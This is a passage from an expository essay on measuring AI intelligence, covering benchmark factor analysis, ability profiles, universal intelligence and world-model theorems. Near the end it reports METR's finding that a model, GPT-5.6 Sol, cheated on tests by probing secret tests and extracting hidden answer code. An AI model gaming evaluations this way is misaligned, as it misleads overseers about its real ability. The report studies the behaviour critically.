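Even random scores produce a first eigenvalue above 1, so he checked how large it could get by chance. He shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times to remove any connection between benchmarks. The first eigenvalue exceeded 2.06 in only 5% of the shuffled tables, so the actual value of 4.50 is far too large to be due to chance. The second eigenvalue, 0.35, was well below what shuffling produced, so there is no evidence of a second factor.

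Each model gets a score on the factor, which Krakauer rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Llama 2 70B Chat, from July 2023, scored 0, GPT-4 scored 58, GPT-4o scored 86, and o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 scored 100. The score of 0 only means that Llama 2 was the weakest of the 19 models, and it could still answer many of the questions.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found the same pattern in a much larger sample. Across 156 models and ten benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor.

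The figures of 66%, 75% and 90% are all higher than the 40–60% that g typically accounts for in people, but this does not mean that AI models are more general than people, because the percentage depends on how much the test-takers differ. If a psychologist tested children aged six to sixteen on reading, arithmetic and long jump, the scores would correlate very strongly, because the older children would do better at everything. Among sixteen-year-olds alone, long jump scores would predict reading scores much less well. Krakauer's 19 models are like the mixed-age group of children, because they include weak models from 2023 and much stronger ones from a year or two later.

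### Did the factor get weaker?

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose and then fell as companies began to specialize their models. He divided the models into four periods and calculated the first factor's share of the variance in each. Leaving out GPQA Diamond gave him a few more models:

| Period | Models | Share of variance on four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
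| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

The fall from 92% to 64% is large, but the last figure comes from only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to test. For the seven models of the third period, one shuffled table in twenty had a first eigenvalue of at least 2.56, which is 64% of 4. With only four models, unrelated benchmarks would reach that figure more often. The last row is therefore compatible with a weaker factor, an unchanged one or none at all.

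The comparison between the second and third periods is more reliable. On all five benchmarks, with seven models in each period, the share fell from 92% to 77%. Both figures are well above what chance would produce, so there was a general factor in each period. However, the shuffling test doesn't show that the factor weakened, and with so few models, replacing one or two could change either figure considerably.

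The models could also have stayed equally general while the benchmarks became too easy to show it, which is a simpler explanation than specialization. The models' average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. When most models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, the remaining differences between them are small and depend more on luck and faulty questions. Correlations then shrink for the same reason that mental tests predict performance less well among people an employer has already selected.

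Krakauer's other evidence for specialization is that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks become negative after he subtracts the general factor, and the ten average −0.24. He interprets this as a trade-off, in which improving one ability weakens another. But the subtraction would produce negative correlations even without a trade-off. It removes what a model's five scores have in common, so the five remainders must add up to roughly zero, and if one is positive, the others must be negative on balance. With five equally weighted benchmarks, this alone gives an average correlation of −1 / (5 − 1), or −0.25.

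After he removed the general factor, scores in competition mathematics and doctoral-level science still correlated at 0.59, and scores in primary-school arithmetic and programming at 0.53. Some models may therefore be relatively better at hard reasoning and others at carrying out routine steps, but nineteen models are too few to be sure.

### What could produce the factor

Language models can do well or badly on every benchmark without having more or less of a single general ability. Thomson's model, in which tests draw on overlapping sets of small elements, applies to neural networks as well as to people. AI models also differ in ways that schoolchildren do not, and four of these differences could produce a general factor: release date, size, training data and preparation for benchmarks. Researchers have tested the first two.

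To test whether release date explained the general factor, Krakauer estimated how each benchmark's scores rose over time and kept only the difference between each model's score and the score expected for its date. For example, a model that scored 80% on MATH when 70% was typical for its release month would count as +10. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. Removing its effect lowered the first factor's share from 90% to 77%, but all ten correlations stayed positive. Steady progress therefore inflates the general factor but doesn't fully explain it.

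This correction does not remove the effect of model size. A company may release a small model and a large one on the same day, and the large one will usually do better on everything. In Ilić and Gignac's study, the number of parameters accounted for about a quarter of the variance in the general factor.

Kearns tested the effect of model size more directly in his Oxford master's thesis. His subject is construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to. If two mathematics benchmarks measure mathematical ability, scores on them should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a history quiz. When all benchmarks correlate strongly with each other, there is little evidence that any of them measures a specific ability.

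Kearns used the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 tasks, which included detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. He compared an ordinary factor analysis with a statistical model in which a language model's abilities depend partly on the logarithm of its parameter count, so that growing from 1 to 10 billion has the same effect as growing from 10 to 100 billion. Including size improved the fit and removed the dominant factor. He concludes that this factor was apparently a stand-in for size. His model's ability estimates also predicted scores on held-back tasks better than estimates from a rival method, which summarizes benchmark scores before relating them to size.

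Size may be what gives a model a general ability, just as sixteen-year-olds are more able than six-year-olds even though age explains the difference. Kearns's result does not refute this, and he notes that his method cannot establish causes. But the result does remove one reason for believing in a single ability, because a larger network could also just have room for more facts and more separate procedures. The addition network and the larger models in which researchers have traced separate routes and shortcuts make this second possibility realistic.

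These studies don't test the other two explanations. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text that contain chemistry, computer code and mathematics. A company that collects more of this text, or filters it better, may improve its model in all three subjects. To find out how much this matters, researchers could train otherwise identical models on different mixtures of text and see whether the correlations between benchmarks change.

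Companies also know which benchmarks their customers and competitors look at. A company that works hard to raise its score on MATH will probably work on GSM8K and HumanEval too, and its model will then do better on all three than a model from a company that doesn't. Some benchmark questions also end up in training texts, so a model can reproduce the answers. Krakauer raises the problem of tuning models to benchmarks, but he took most of his scores from developers' own reports and could not measure how much tuning affected them. If tuning were the main cause of the factor, the correlations should weaken on questions that no developer had seen.

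### Achievement or intelligence?

Even if the factor reflects what models can do, that ability may not count as intelligence. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac concluded that their factor showed "artificial general achievement". They thought it resembled crystallized ability, or acquired knowledge, and found little evidence of anything like fluid ability. If a model was trained on thousands of questions much like those on a benchmark, answering the benchmark's questions is hardly the kind of novel goal that Gignac and Szodorai's definition of intelligence requires.

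The argument is convincing for a benchmark like MMLU, where a model can answer many questions by remembering textbooks. It is weaker for problems that require several steps, since a model can have seen many similar problems and still need to work out the answer to a new one. Ilić and Gignac's scores also date from March 2024, before developers released reasoning models such as o1. Their finding is good evidence about the models of that time, but it may not apply to later ones.

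Haznitrama and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of ability by giving ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, versions of tests that psychologists use on people. One was based on Raven's puzzles, which are incomplete grids of shapes. When the puzzles were shown as pictures, the models' scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average on 11 standard benchmarks. Raven's puzzles measure fluid ability, so this would be surprising if the benchmarks measured something like it too.

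But the sample was tiny, and the models often misread the pictures or invented details, which made it hard to tell whether they could reason about the shapes. When Haznitrama and colleagues replaced the shapes with letters and other symbols, the best models did at least as well as people. The combined score on all their tests, which also included a searching game and a card-sorting game, correlated at 0.86 with the benchmark average. The evidence is therefore mixed, and the correlation of 0.09 may mostly reflect errors in reading the pictures.

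The searching game shows more about understanding. The player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can no longer contain one. People mainly had trouble remembering which boxes they had opened, and they made almost no mistakes when they had a record of their moves. The models always had this record, yet several scored close to zero on the hardest picture version. On one version, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the picture came with a description in words that added no information. GPT-5 had understood the rules well enough to play almost perfectly, but its ability to use them depended on how the boxes were presented, a weakness that a single factor score would hide.

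### From one number to a profile

An average can hide even simpler differences. The two hypothetical agents both scored 0.625, but only one was reliable on easy questions. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that we should therefore look at how a model's success changes with difficulty. They think this tells us how general the model is, and that we gain nothing by supposing that a hidden property called intelligence produces the result.

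They illustrate the argument with three engineers who design robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot on all three sports, the second trains one on two, and the third looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence". The third fails because Dhar and colleagues stipulate that the sports make incompatible demands, so the example cannot show that a common ability never exists. Good balance, for instance, would help in all three. But they are right about the more modest point that we can measure breadth without deciding whether such an ability exists.

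Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, developed a method for measuring difficulty. They grade each question on 18 scales, which include verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and several kinds of knowledge. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5+, for a very high one. The comprehension scale measures how hard it is to understand the meaning of a text or another representation of ideas:

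| Level | What the task demands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No understanding of language or meaning | Pushing an out-of-reach banana through a gap in a fence with a stick |
| 1 | The literal meaning of a simple statement | Reading that a blue bird was flying, and saying who was flying |
| 2 | A basic inference from clear information | Reading that Sarah saw dark clouds and took an umbrella, and saying why she took it |
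| 3 | Implied meanings and connections between several ideas | Noticing that a company's handbook praises work-life balance but expects staff to respond to urgent matters after hours |
| 4 | Several layers of meaning, combined from different sources | Working out what really happened in a story whose narrators are all biased and know only part of it |
| 5+ | Very intricate or abstract systems of ideas | Following a legal document whose clauses modify one another through cross-references and nested conditions |

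The example at level 0 is similar to the food tube. A monkey can solve the tube without verbal comprehension, but it may still understand something about the tube. The scale therefore grades understanding of only one kind of target, and an animal at the bottom of it could be higher on a scale for physical reasoning. Technical words do not raise a question's level. A short question about the boiling point of an obscure chemical is easy to comprehend, and its difficulty counts on the scale for scientific knowledge instead.

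Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. Its grades correlated at 0.86 on average with grades agreed by five people. They then gave the questions to 15 models. To measure a model's comprehension, they used only questions on which no other demand was graded higher than comprehension, so that wrong answers were less likely to be due to a lack of chemistry or algebra. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level of comprehension demand, and took the level where the curve crosses 50% as the model's ability.

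Suppose a model answers 94% of the questions correctly at level 2, 77% at level 3, 43% at level 4 and 14% at level 5. Its success rate falls by 34 percentage points between levels 3 and 4 and reaches 50% after the first 27, so its ability is about 3 + 27 / 34, or 3.8. It will still get some questions below that level wrong. It will nearly always explain Sarah's umbrella and will usually notice the contradiction in the handbook, but it will misunderstand the story with biased narrators more often than not.

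This number is more stable than an average score. On questions about natural science, Llama 3.1 405B got 62% right overall and had an ability of 4.3. If someone added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level of difficulty would not change. Its ability also doesn't depend on which other models the researchers tested, whereas a factor score does, because adding models can change the factor itself. For example, Burnell found three factors in 2023, and Ilić and Gignac found a different structure a year later.

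The 18 abilities form a profile, which can explain a failure as well as predict it. If a model has an ability of 4 in comprehension and 2 in logical reasoning, and a puzzle demands 1 in comprehension and 4 in logical reasoning, we should expect the model to understand the question but get the answer wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested such predictions with a statistical program that estimated a model's chance of success from a question's grades. When they compared a question the model got right with one it got wrong, the program had given the first a higher chance about 84% of the time. For questions from benchmarks the program had not learned from, the figure was 75%. A model's overall average would do no better than chance, since it is the same for both questions.

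The profiles also show patterns that a general factor hides. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Reasoning models, even small ones, did considerably better than ordinary models on logic and mathematics. They were also better at picking out relevant information and at working out what people think, though only about 300 questions tested this last ability. A small reasoning model might therefore have the same average score as a large ordinary model, despite knowing less and reasoning better.

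The levels are less precise than a score like 3.8 suggests. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people should be able to answer at each step up a scale. This is plausible for knowledge, where the levels correspond roughly to stages of education, but almost any adult can explain both why Sarah took an umbrella and, if the text gives the reason, why the bird was flying. Zhou and colleagues did not check the rule by giving all the questions to large samples of people. A question at level 4 is more demanding than one at level 2, but not necessarily twice as demanding.

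### What a high score implies about understanding

On an ability-based account, a model's high scores on mathematics, programming and science benchmarks are some evidence that it understands those subjects. A shortcut that produces right answers in one subject will often fail in another, so success in all of them is harder to attribute to shortcuts. This evidence comes from the model's own answers and their range, so it would be just as strong if no other model had been tested.

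The factor adds a basis for prediction, since a model with a high factor score will probably do well on another benchmark of the same kind. Kearns describes a study in which Ruan and colleagues summarized 77 models' scores on seven benchmarks with three numbers and used weaker models' results to predict how stronger ones would do on more complex tasks. Such predictions are useful to anyone choosing or planning a model, just as a mental test is useful to an employer. But a chemist who wants to know whether a model understands buoyancy would learn more by asking it about buoyancy than by looking at its factor score.

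Models with high scores can also have surprising gaps. GPT-4o scored 86 on Krakauer's scale and DeepSeek-R1 scored 100, yet in Mancoridis and colleagues' test both often failed to use concepts they had defined correctly. Part of the reason is that a score of 100 only meant being the best of 19 models. The benchmarks also mostly score answers, and few test whether a model can apply the same idea in several ways.

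The comprehension scale gives a better measure of degree, because it describes what a model at each level can usually do. But it still relies on right answers, and a model might answer the question about Sarah correctly just because clouds and umbrellas often occur together in texts. A tester could check for this by changing the story so that she was returning the umbrella to a friend, and seeing whether the model still answered "because it might rain".

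A general factor would look the same whether large models used one mechanism for many tasks or just had more separate mechanisms than small models, so someone with a model-based account needs evidence from inside the network. If one component helped a model with chemistry, programming and stories, disabling it should lower the scores on all three. Researchers have found small examples of such sharing, like the component that Claude uses both for sums and for the dates of journal volumes, but they would have to find it on a much larger scale to show that a general factor corresponds to a general mechanism.

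The scores in Krakauer's table also may not apply to the models many people now use. Developers designed the benchmarks for models working alone, but these models can search the web and run programs. Krakauer compares testing such a model without its tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence without letting them write anything down. A calculator may let a model reach many more goals even if the model understands arithmetic no better than before.

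## The ideal goal-achiever: does success at goals require understanding?

Tools can improve a system's results without improving its understanding, but nobody could give a system a separate tool for every possible goal. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A system that was very intelligent in this sense might have to understand its surroundings, or it might succeed without understanding anything.

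### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter turn their definition into a formula. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible, but since anything can earn a reward, this covers many goals. In one example, someone tosses two coins each round and the agent earns a reward for guessing how many will land heads. It should always guess one if the coins are fair, but change its guess if they turn out to be biased.

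The agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every environment, weighted by the simplicity of the environment and added up:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), for all environments μ in E

The symbols have these meanings:

- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.
- π is the agent, which is a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
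- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a chosen computer called the reference machine.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. If a test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, but it gives 58 when k is 5.

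Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one with a complexity of 3 and a complicated one with a complexity of 10:

| | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple environment | 2⁻³ = 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Complicated environment | 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

A scores 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.001 × 0.1, or about 0.113. B scores 0.125 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 1.0, or about 0.063. B does perfectly in the complicated environment, but the simple one counts 128 times as much. Similarly, the chess computer Deep Blue would score very low because it plays one complicated game superbly and can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter would expect a higher score from a basic learning program that remembers which actions have led to reward.

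Agents also lose points for failing to look ahead. In one example, an agent is on a playground slide, and the rewards halve each round to keep the total below 1. Resting at the bottom for the first two rounds earns 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.05. Climbing and then sliding down earns 0 + 1/4. An agent that considers only its next reward will stay at the bottom.

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had described earlier and which no computer could run. AIXI considers every environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

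Universal intelligence differs from g because an agent's score does not depend on how it compares with other agents. It also doesn't require abilities to be positively correlated. In a population of agents like A and B, those that did better in one environment would do worse in the other, so there would be no positive manifold, but every agent would still have a score.

### Objections and replies

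The ranking of A and B depends on the reference machine. A different machine might describe the second environment with a very short built-in command and need a longer program for the first. If this swapped the two complexities, A would score about 0.013 and B about 0.125, reversing their order.

Legg and Hutter reply that changing machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, the length of a program that makes the new machine imitate the old one. They expect switching between two simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. But a few bits can matter a lot when they are in an exponent, and seven were enough to reverse the result in the example.

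Hutter later helped to show how serious the problem is. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe a reference machine that gives great weight to an environment where any departure from a certain routine leads to zero reward for ever. An AIXI built on this machine would follow the routine, however foolish, as long as it expected some reward from doing so, and would never find out that the threat was false. They also prove that a suitable choice of reference machine can put AIXI as close as we like to the bottom of the scale, or any given agent that a computer can run as close as we like to the top. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective". There is no agreed definition of a natural machine, so nobody can yet settle which ranking is right by dismissing these machines as contrived, although Leike and Hutter admit that one of their constructions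 is unnatural.

Another objection is to giving simpler environments more weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Infinitely many environments would still need to be weighted, and any other choice of weights would also favour some agents over others.

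Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, because no program can work out the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. Legg and Hutter answer that a definition does not have to be a practical test. They compare their definition to that of a random sequence as one that no program can compress. No finite set of checks can prove that a sequence is random, but if we defined randomness as passing certain checks, someone could design a regular sequence that passed them all.

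A practical test could use a sample of environments and a measure of complexity that also counts a program's running time. Hernández-Orallo's C-Test does something similar with puzzles in which the test-taker finds the next letter in a sequence or a missing earlier one. In "a, a, z, c, y, e, x", for example, the next letter is g because two simple sequences alternate. Legg and Hutter mainly criticize the C-Test for being static, since the test-taker answers set questions rather than interacting with an environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test from the full definition is not straightforward.

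The objection most relevant to understanding is that the formula ignores how an agent succeeds. Blockhead would get full credit for the replies it looks up, and Legg and Hutter accept this. They answer Searle's Chinese Room similarly, arguing that understanding is of no practical concern if it makes no measurable difference to performance. If it does make a difference, the score must partly measure it, because the score covers performance in every well-defined situation.

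This answer is reasonable, but if understanding matters in only some environments, a single total cannot show which ones.

### Four signs of understanding

Kristinn Thórisson and his colleagues propose a definition that connects understanding with goals. They define it as having a model of how a phenomenon's parts relate to each other and to other things. An agent understands the phenomenon better when its models capture these relations more accurately and completely. Understanding can be uneven as well as partial. Someone may know how an engine's parts interact but not what the engine does in a car, or the reverse.

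Since we usually can't inspect an agent's models, Bieger and Thórisson suggest in *Evaluating Understanding* that we look for four signs of understanding. They illustrate these signs with electronic circuits. An AND gate is on only when both inputs are on, an OR gate is on when at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input.

| Sign of understanding | Example |
|---|---|
| Predicting the phenomenon | Working out from an AND gate's being on that both inputs were on |
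| Achieving goals with it | Switching on a circuit's output before a deadline while controlling only two of its three inputs |
| Explaining it | Saying that an AND gate came on because of the input that has just changed, not the one that was on all along |
| Re-creating it | Building an OR gate from an AND gate and three NOT gates |

Bieger and Thórisson think that an agent without understanding might show some of these signs but is unlikely to show all four. Correlations are often enough for prediction, and memorized actions can be enough to achieve goals in tasks that never change. Failure doesn't prove a lack of understanding either, because an agent may have an accurate model of a circuit but be unable to reason backwards from an output to the inputs.

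On this account, understanding consists in having models, and an agent's abilities are used to test for it. Achieving goals is only evidence of understanding, so a crow that can get food past a trap but can't explain how may still understand the trap to some degree. Bieger and Thórisson also suggest, plausibly but without proof, that general intelligence may require understanding, because an agent needs to know why something worked in the past to adapt it to new situations.

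### Coping with a changed environment

Richens and Everitt (2024) tried to supply one in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They asked what an agent must have learned if it keeps making good decisions when its environment changes. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. She can't experiment on the patients, so she has to work out in advance how the treatment changes what their symptoms mean.

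The proof works by recovering the agent's causal knowledge from its decisions. Suppose the doctor has to say whether a typical patient is ill, and we tell her that a drug has cured a random share of the patients. If she switches from "ill" to "healthy" when that share passes 37.5%, she must believe that 80% were ill originally, because 80% of the remaining 62.5%, or half of all patients, would then still be ill. If we tell her instead that a syrup has stopped everyone's cough, and she expects as many patients to be ill as before, she evidently treats coughing as an effect of the disease and not a cause. With enough questions like these, we can reconstruct which factors she thinks affect which, and how strongly.

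Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision problems of the kind they consider, if an agent makes the best decision after every such change, its decisions contain a complete causal model of everything that affects its results. If its decisions are only nearly the best, the model is approximately right but may leave out weak causes. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions after any of these changes.

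The proof assumes that the agent knows what has changed. This makes the agent's task easier, so an agent that copes without being told must have learned at least as much. The proof also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, as when a doctor diagnoses patients but does not treat them. Richens and Everitt expect to be able to drop this second assumption. The most demanding condition is that the agent can cope with changes to every relevant factor. No real doctor could do this, and someone who copes with fewer changes may have a much less complete model.

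Richens and Everitt conclude that robust control requires "understanding", by which they mean having learned a causal model. This fits James Woodward's view that explanations answer what-if questions, since a causal model can answer many of them. Richens and Everitt contrast their conclusion with the idea that deep learning offers competence without understanding. They mention AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins accurately but, according to research they cite, has not improved scientists' understanding of how proteins fold. But AlphaFold itself could still have learned something about folding that scientists have not managed to extract.

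### Reaching distant goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, kept the environment the same and varied the goals. Their environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules. The agent can always see which state it is in, can get from any state to any other, and has at least two possible actions.

A world model, in their sense, gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. This is narrower than common usage. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also use the term for things such as video generators and learned simulators. The Othello network's record of the board would not count as a world model here, because it represents the current position but not what each move leads to.

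The agent's goals can be sequences of steps or choices between sequences. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, it has to compare its chances of completing the repair with its chances of finding the engineer.

Richens and colleagues use such choices to extract a world model. Suppose a door sometimes sticks, and we want to know how likely a push is to open it. We give a capable robot a choice between two goals, opening the door on at most 60 of 100 pushes or on more than 60, and it has to commit to one before it starts. We then repeat the choice with other numbers in place of 60. If the robot chooses "more than" for numbers up to about 70 and "at most" for higher ones, each push must have about a 70% chance of opening the door.

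The accuracy of this method depends on how long the goals are and how often the agent fails. If P is the true probability of a change from one state to another, the error in the extracted probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the greatest number of steps in a goal. The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible one. If δ is 0.1, the agent's chance of success is at least 90% of the best possible chance, and if δ is 0.9, it is at least 10%. For a probability of 0.5, the largest possible errors are:

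| Steps in the longest goals | Failure rate of 0.1 | Failure rate of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.22 |
| 10,001 | 0.0075 | 0.022 |

Even an agent that often fails must therefore have learned an accurate model if its goals are long enough, though it may still know very little about rare events.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the extracted models still had low average errors, which shrank as the agents learned to reach longer goals. The result may therefore hold for less reliable agents too, although the real world has far more than 20 states.

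The theorem sets no limit on the error for agents whose goals all have one step, because n − 1 is then zero. Richens and colleagues prove that no other method would do better when an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action. Suppose one button opens a door 90% of the time and another 20% of the time. The first button is the better choice, but it would also be better if the figures were 60% and 50%. The agent's choice therefore shows which button is more likely to work, but not how likely either one is to work. In a longer task these probabilities matter, because the agent may need to decide whether to keep trying the door or take another route.

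### Does containing a model amount to understanding?

The theorems are about an agent's behaviour, so they also apply to an agent that looks up every action in a table. If the table's entries were good enough, someone could use them to calculate the probabilities and reconstruct a world model. LOOK-UP, the program that stores distances for falling objects, contains the relation between time and distance in the same way, since a physicist could work it out from the entries.

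But LOOK-UP never uses the relation, and an agent that contains a model in this sense may never use it either. Richens and colleagues likewise say that the theorem shows a model is encoded in the agent's choices, but not that the agent plans with it, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. Dr Decode, who thinks understanding requires the right internal structure, would therefore want to look inside the agent as well.

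The practical case for an internal model is stronger, because the table would soon become too large, as Blockhead's does. In a world with only 20 states, there are 20⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁵, possible lists of 50 states to visit in order. A real agent that could follow almost any such list would have to work out its actions from something much smaller than a table. This conclusion depends on the range of goals the agent can achieve as well as on the theorem, since the proof requires success at only a small set of either-or goals, which a table might cover.

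The model may also lack causal information, because an agent can predict what will happen without knowing the causes. Suppose a room's temperature and its thermometer's reading always change together. The agent could plan well without knowing which causes the other, as long as nobody interfered. If someone then warmed the thermometer with a hand, an agent that thought the reading controlled the temperature would expect the room to get warmer. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires more causal knowledge than reaching new goals in the same one. Of Thórisson's four signs, such an agent might do well at predicting and achieving goals but badly at explaining.

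In many real tasks, agents cannot see everything that matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the 2025 theorem to such cases. This extension would make the theorem more relevant to real agents, but it would not by itself show that an agent uses the model it encodes.

### Success without understanding: the thermostat

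A thermostat that switches the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21 keeps a room comfortable for years without predicting anything. It understands heating no better than the sugar-seeking bacterium understands food. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler and left the wiring as it was, the thermostat would respond to a cold room by making it colder, and it would never correct the mistake.

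The thermostat is not a counterexample to the theorems, because it has a single goal and doesn't adapt to changes. It might seem to contradict the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 and which people often take to show that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem proves much less, roughly that the controller always responds to the same state in the same way. By that standard, even a switch stuck in the "on" position would count as a model of the room.

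A thermostat's lack of understanding hardly matters to its owner. The engineer who designed it needed to understand something about heating, but the device only has to follow a rule that works in ordinary rooms. Understanding becomes useful when conditions change in ways the designer didn't plan for.

Success in a single case can also come from luck. Legg and Hutter imagine someone who lays out twenty $10 notes and points to them one at a time, asking "Yes or no?" The player keeps the note after each "yes" and loses it after each "no". A sensible player will soon say "yes" every time, but in the thirteenth round the questioner shoots players who say "yes". A player who hasn't worked out the pattern may say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter therefore measure expected success over many environments, where such luck should mostly even out.

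### Understanding without success: the oracle

Some proposals for safer AI, which Richens and colleagues mention briefly, involve building a passive oracle instead of an agent. An oracle would have a world model and answer questions but would not act on the world. Suppose one could predict the tides anywhere on earth, explain them, and say how they would change if the moon were twice as far away. It would understand the tides on either an ability-based or a model-based account, even though it never acted.

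Whether the oracle succeeds at goals depends on whether answering counts as a goal. In Legg and Hutter's formula, an answer is an action like any other. The oracle would do well in environments that reward correct answers, such as the coin-guessing game, and badly in those that require it to move something. A sailor who followed its advice might reach a harbour that neither could have reached alone. The successful agent would then be the two together, though the oracle would have most of the understanding.

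Legg and Hutter argue that if an agent had no goal to apply its intelligence to, nobody could observe that intelligence and it would have no practical consequences. But the oracle's answers are observable and may be very useful, so this argument does not apply to it. A system can therefore understand something without achieving goals with it, as long as it can show its understanding in some other way.

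Understanding can also fail to bring success when a system does act. An engineer may know exactly why a bridge is going to collapse but have no authority to close it. An agent may have an accurate world model and still plan badly, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. Their theorem shows only that a successful agent has a world model, so it does not guarantee that an agent with such a model will succeed.

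### Which goal counts?

All these arguments assume that we know which goal an agent is supposed to reach. In June 2026, the research group METR (2026) found that the choice of goal greatly affected its measurements of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that it can complete half the time. Task length is the time a person would need, not how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

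GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic set-up. By cheating, METR means exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its early submissions to find out about the secret tests that would check its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts:

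| How METR scores cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals at software and research tasks, based on the general trend in AI and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. METR had to let OpenAI review and approve its post, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

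The cheating attempts succeeded if the goal was to submit something that the checking program accepts, but failed if it was to solve the problem as the instructions require. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the reward defines the goal, so an agent that tricks the checker into giving it full marks has done well. Legg and Hutter see a related problem in letting an agent control its own reward, since a perfect agent would then give itself the maximum. They suggest that a more accurate framework would have a separate system assess what has happened and decide how much reward the agent deserves. METR's staff did that job when they decided which attempts were cheating.

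Cheating also changes what we can infer about understanding from a success. A model that finds a way to read a hidden test has probably understood something about the testing software, which can be harder to work out than the task itself. But its high score is no evidence that it understood the problem it was supposed to solve. It might have been able to solve that problem honestly, but we can't tell from an attempt in which it cheated.

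## One 2026 model judged by rival definitions of intelligence

METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed because METR scored the same behaviour in three ways. Similarly, people who agree about what a model can do may still dispute whether artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has arrived because they define intelligence differently. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, shows how much the definition matters. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls it the world's "most intelligent and aligned model". OpenAI launched a successor in November, but ARC Prize, a foundation that tests how well AI systems learn, analysed the September model in detail in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

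### Doing what people can do

Seven months before Astra, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that some AI systems were already generally intelligent. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes them at length. They informally define a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They give no exact threshold because they think any would be arbitrary, but they regard people as clearly generally intelligent and a pocket calculator as clearly not.

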